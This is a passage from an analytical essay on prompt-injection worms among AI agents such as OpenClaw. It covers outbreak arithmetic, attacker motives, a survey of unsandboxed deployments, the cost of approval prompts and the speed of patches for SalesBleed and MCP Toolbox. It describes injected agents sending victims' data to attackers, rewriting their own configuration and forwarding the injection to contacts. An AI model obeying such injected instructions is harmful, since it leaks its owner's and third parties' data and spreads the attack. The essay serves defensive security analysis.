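Attackers may also have had too few targets. Suppose an infected assistant emails 50 people before its owner cleans it, and one in ten of the agents that read those emails becomes infected. If 10% of the recipients have an agent reading their email, the assistant infects 0.5 others on average and the outbreak dies out. If 60% do, it infects three and the outbreak grows. If more people start using such agents, an injection that fails this year could succeed in two years' time without any change in the models.

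In August 2026, the security writer Daniel Miessler suggested in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* that attackers were waiting to launch a worm until most people had AI reading their messages, perhaps in late 2026 or early 2027. In his scenario, they have already spent months or years collecting email addresses and web forms. The worm would send each victim's data to the attacker and then send itself to the victim's contacts.

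Waiting is risky, though. Unlike an address list, which stays useful, an injection may stop working when the model changes, and OpenAI's sixfold improvement against direct injections took only four months. Another attacker might also strike first and prompt everyone to tighten their defences. A government that can keep finding new injections might reasonably wait, but a criminal with one good injection has more reason to use it now.

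Many thieves also don't need a worm. An attacker could have used SalesBleed to take a company's sales records with a single form. Miessler notes that a mass theft would lead victims to change their passwords within hours, while an attacker who used stolen passwords quietly might go unnoticed for months. Worms suit attackers who want disruption or publicity, or who can't reach their real target directly. If most attackers want money, the lack of worms may be due more to their goals than to anybody's defences.

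### What operators switch on

OpenClaw already included a sandbox that stopped *AgentWorm* in every test, so the researchers checked whether people used it. On April 27, 2026, they searched GitHub for OpenClaw's main configuration file. They found 104 copies in 88 projects and kept 82 of the copies after removing duplicates and files their software couldn't read.

| Type of file | Number | Restricted commands | Sandbox | Required a login |
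|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Users' backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Community templates for Docker | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| All 82 files, including other templates | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

None of the active deployments used a sandbox or restricted the agent's commands. Most of the backups did require a login, so their owners had given some thought to security. A login keeps strangers from connecting to the agent directly, but it doesn't stop a worm, which arrives in a message the agent is supposed to read.

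Fourteen deployments are a tiny sample of about 40,000 active agents. Even if the researchers had picked them at random, as many as 23% of all deployments could have had a sandbox without one turning up. Adding the 36 backups, which people had also run at some point, lowers that limit to about 7%, so if sandboxes were widely used, sampling error alone couldn't explain why none turned up.

Bias is a bigger worry, because people who publish their configuration are unusual. Companies and careful owners tend to keep such files private, which would make the sample look less secure than the population. But people who use GitHub are probably more technically skilled than the average owner, who may never have opened the file. It's hard to say which effect is larger. Some protections may also not appear in the files, since an owner can run all of OpenClaw inside a virtual machine or on a spare computer.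 That would limit the damage to the owner's other files, but a worm could still live in the agent's configuration and spread through its messages.

Only 2 of the 14 active deployments had a login, compared with 29 of the 36 backups, which is also odd. Some owners may have set the login elsewhere or removed it before publishing. The "active deployments" may also include experiments that nobody relied on, which could skew so small a sample. The survey makes it likely that few hobbyists use the sandbox, but it is poor evidence about companies, and it describes only April 2026.

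The researchers also examined 393 community templates that new owners can copy for the file that sets an agent's personality and rules. About 45% contained some security advice, such as never to record passwords, but none included advice to protect the agent's configuration files from other agents' instructions. *AgentWorm* exploits this weakness.

### Why the controls stay off

OpenClaw leaves defences such as its sandbox off by default. Its agents run whatever tools the model chooses unless the owner sets stricter rules. Its marketplace scans extensions for known malware but doesn't require anybody to review the code. These defaults help the project grow because a new agent works immediately. The sandbox would also discard changes that the owner wants, such as an agent's updates to its own instructions after a correction.

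Owners who do turn on controls may end up with extra work and little protection. *AgentWorm* lists 14 GitHub complaints from February to April 2026 about the system that asks for approval before an agent runs a command. One user chose "Always Allow" for a harmless command and found that this had approved the whole command-line program, which can run anything. Another reported that a security setting had no effect in a new release. A third spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to an older version. These cases don't show how common the problems are, because people whose approvals work smoothly have no reason to file a complaint.

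The third owner may have made a sensible choice. At 25 minutes a day for 240 working days, approvals take 100 hours a year, which costs $5,000 if an hour is worth $50. If an unprotected agent had a 2% chance of infection each year and an infection cost its owner $20,000 (both figures are invented), the expected loss would be $400 a year, far less than the cost of the approvals.

But the owner doesn't bear all the losses. If an infected agent also infects four others, at the same cost to each owner, the total expected loss is $2,000. A sandbox that cost $1,000 a year in lost convenience would be worthwhile for the owners as a group but not for the individual owner. Approvals would still cost more than the losses they prevented. Developers can therefore do more good by making strong controls cheap than by urging owners to be careful. The cheapest way is to switch the sandbox on by default,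 as *AgentWorm* recommends. Owners who needed to could still turn it off.

In commercial products, too, others bear much of the loss. SalesBleed exposed data about a company's customers, who had no say in which agent the company used or what the agent could read. If the theft became public, the company might lose business, and Salesforce might lose the company as a customer. That gives both a reason to prevent theft, but it depends on somebody discovering the theft and tracing it to the agent, which is difficult when the data leaves in an image request.

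Responsibility is also split between model providers and operators. OpenAI trains its models against self-copying injections, while outside commentators want companies to limit which agents can write or send data, as Cross reports. OpenAI can't set those limits, because only the companies using its models know which of their agents need to send email. Miessler argues that companies first need to know every place where AI reads outside text, which may be hard if employees connect new tools themselves.

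### Patching one service or thousands of agents

Salesforce took 78 days to repair its address filter, but it runs the software itself, so the repair protected every customer at once. This also let it make risky Slack actions require confirmation by default for everybody. Google's fix for MCP Toolbox protects only operators who install the new version.

A slow central fix can therefore be better than a quick one that people have to install. Suppose the developers of a self-hosted agent publish a fix within a week, and each week 5% of the operators who are still unpatched install it. Twenty weeks later, 36% are still vulnerable, and the average operator stays exposed for about 21 weeks in total. By comparison, Salesforce's customers were exposed for about 11 weeks after Zenity's report. Automatic updates would remove most of this difference, but some owners turn them off because a new release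 can break a setting they rely on, as the complaints about OpenClaw suggest.

Model providers can also improve many agents at once. An operator who uses a hosted model may get better resistance to injection by switching to a new version. This helps less on OpenClaw, whose most popular models include some that *AgentWorm* infected easily. Operators who download a model and run it themselves keep its weaknesses until they replace it.

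Even the central fixes were slow compared with a worm. *AgentWorm* projected that on its most compliant model, an outbreak would approach its peak in seven or eight cycles of contact between agents, or about a week if a cycle lasts a day. Salesforce would presumably react faster to a live outbreak than to a private report, and it could switch off a feature for all customers within hours. Nobody can switch off 40,000 separately run OpenClaw agents, although the marketplace could remove a malicious extension and chat services could block the messages they carry.
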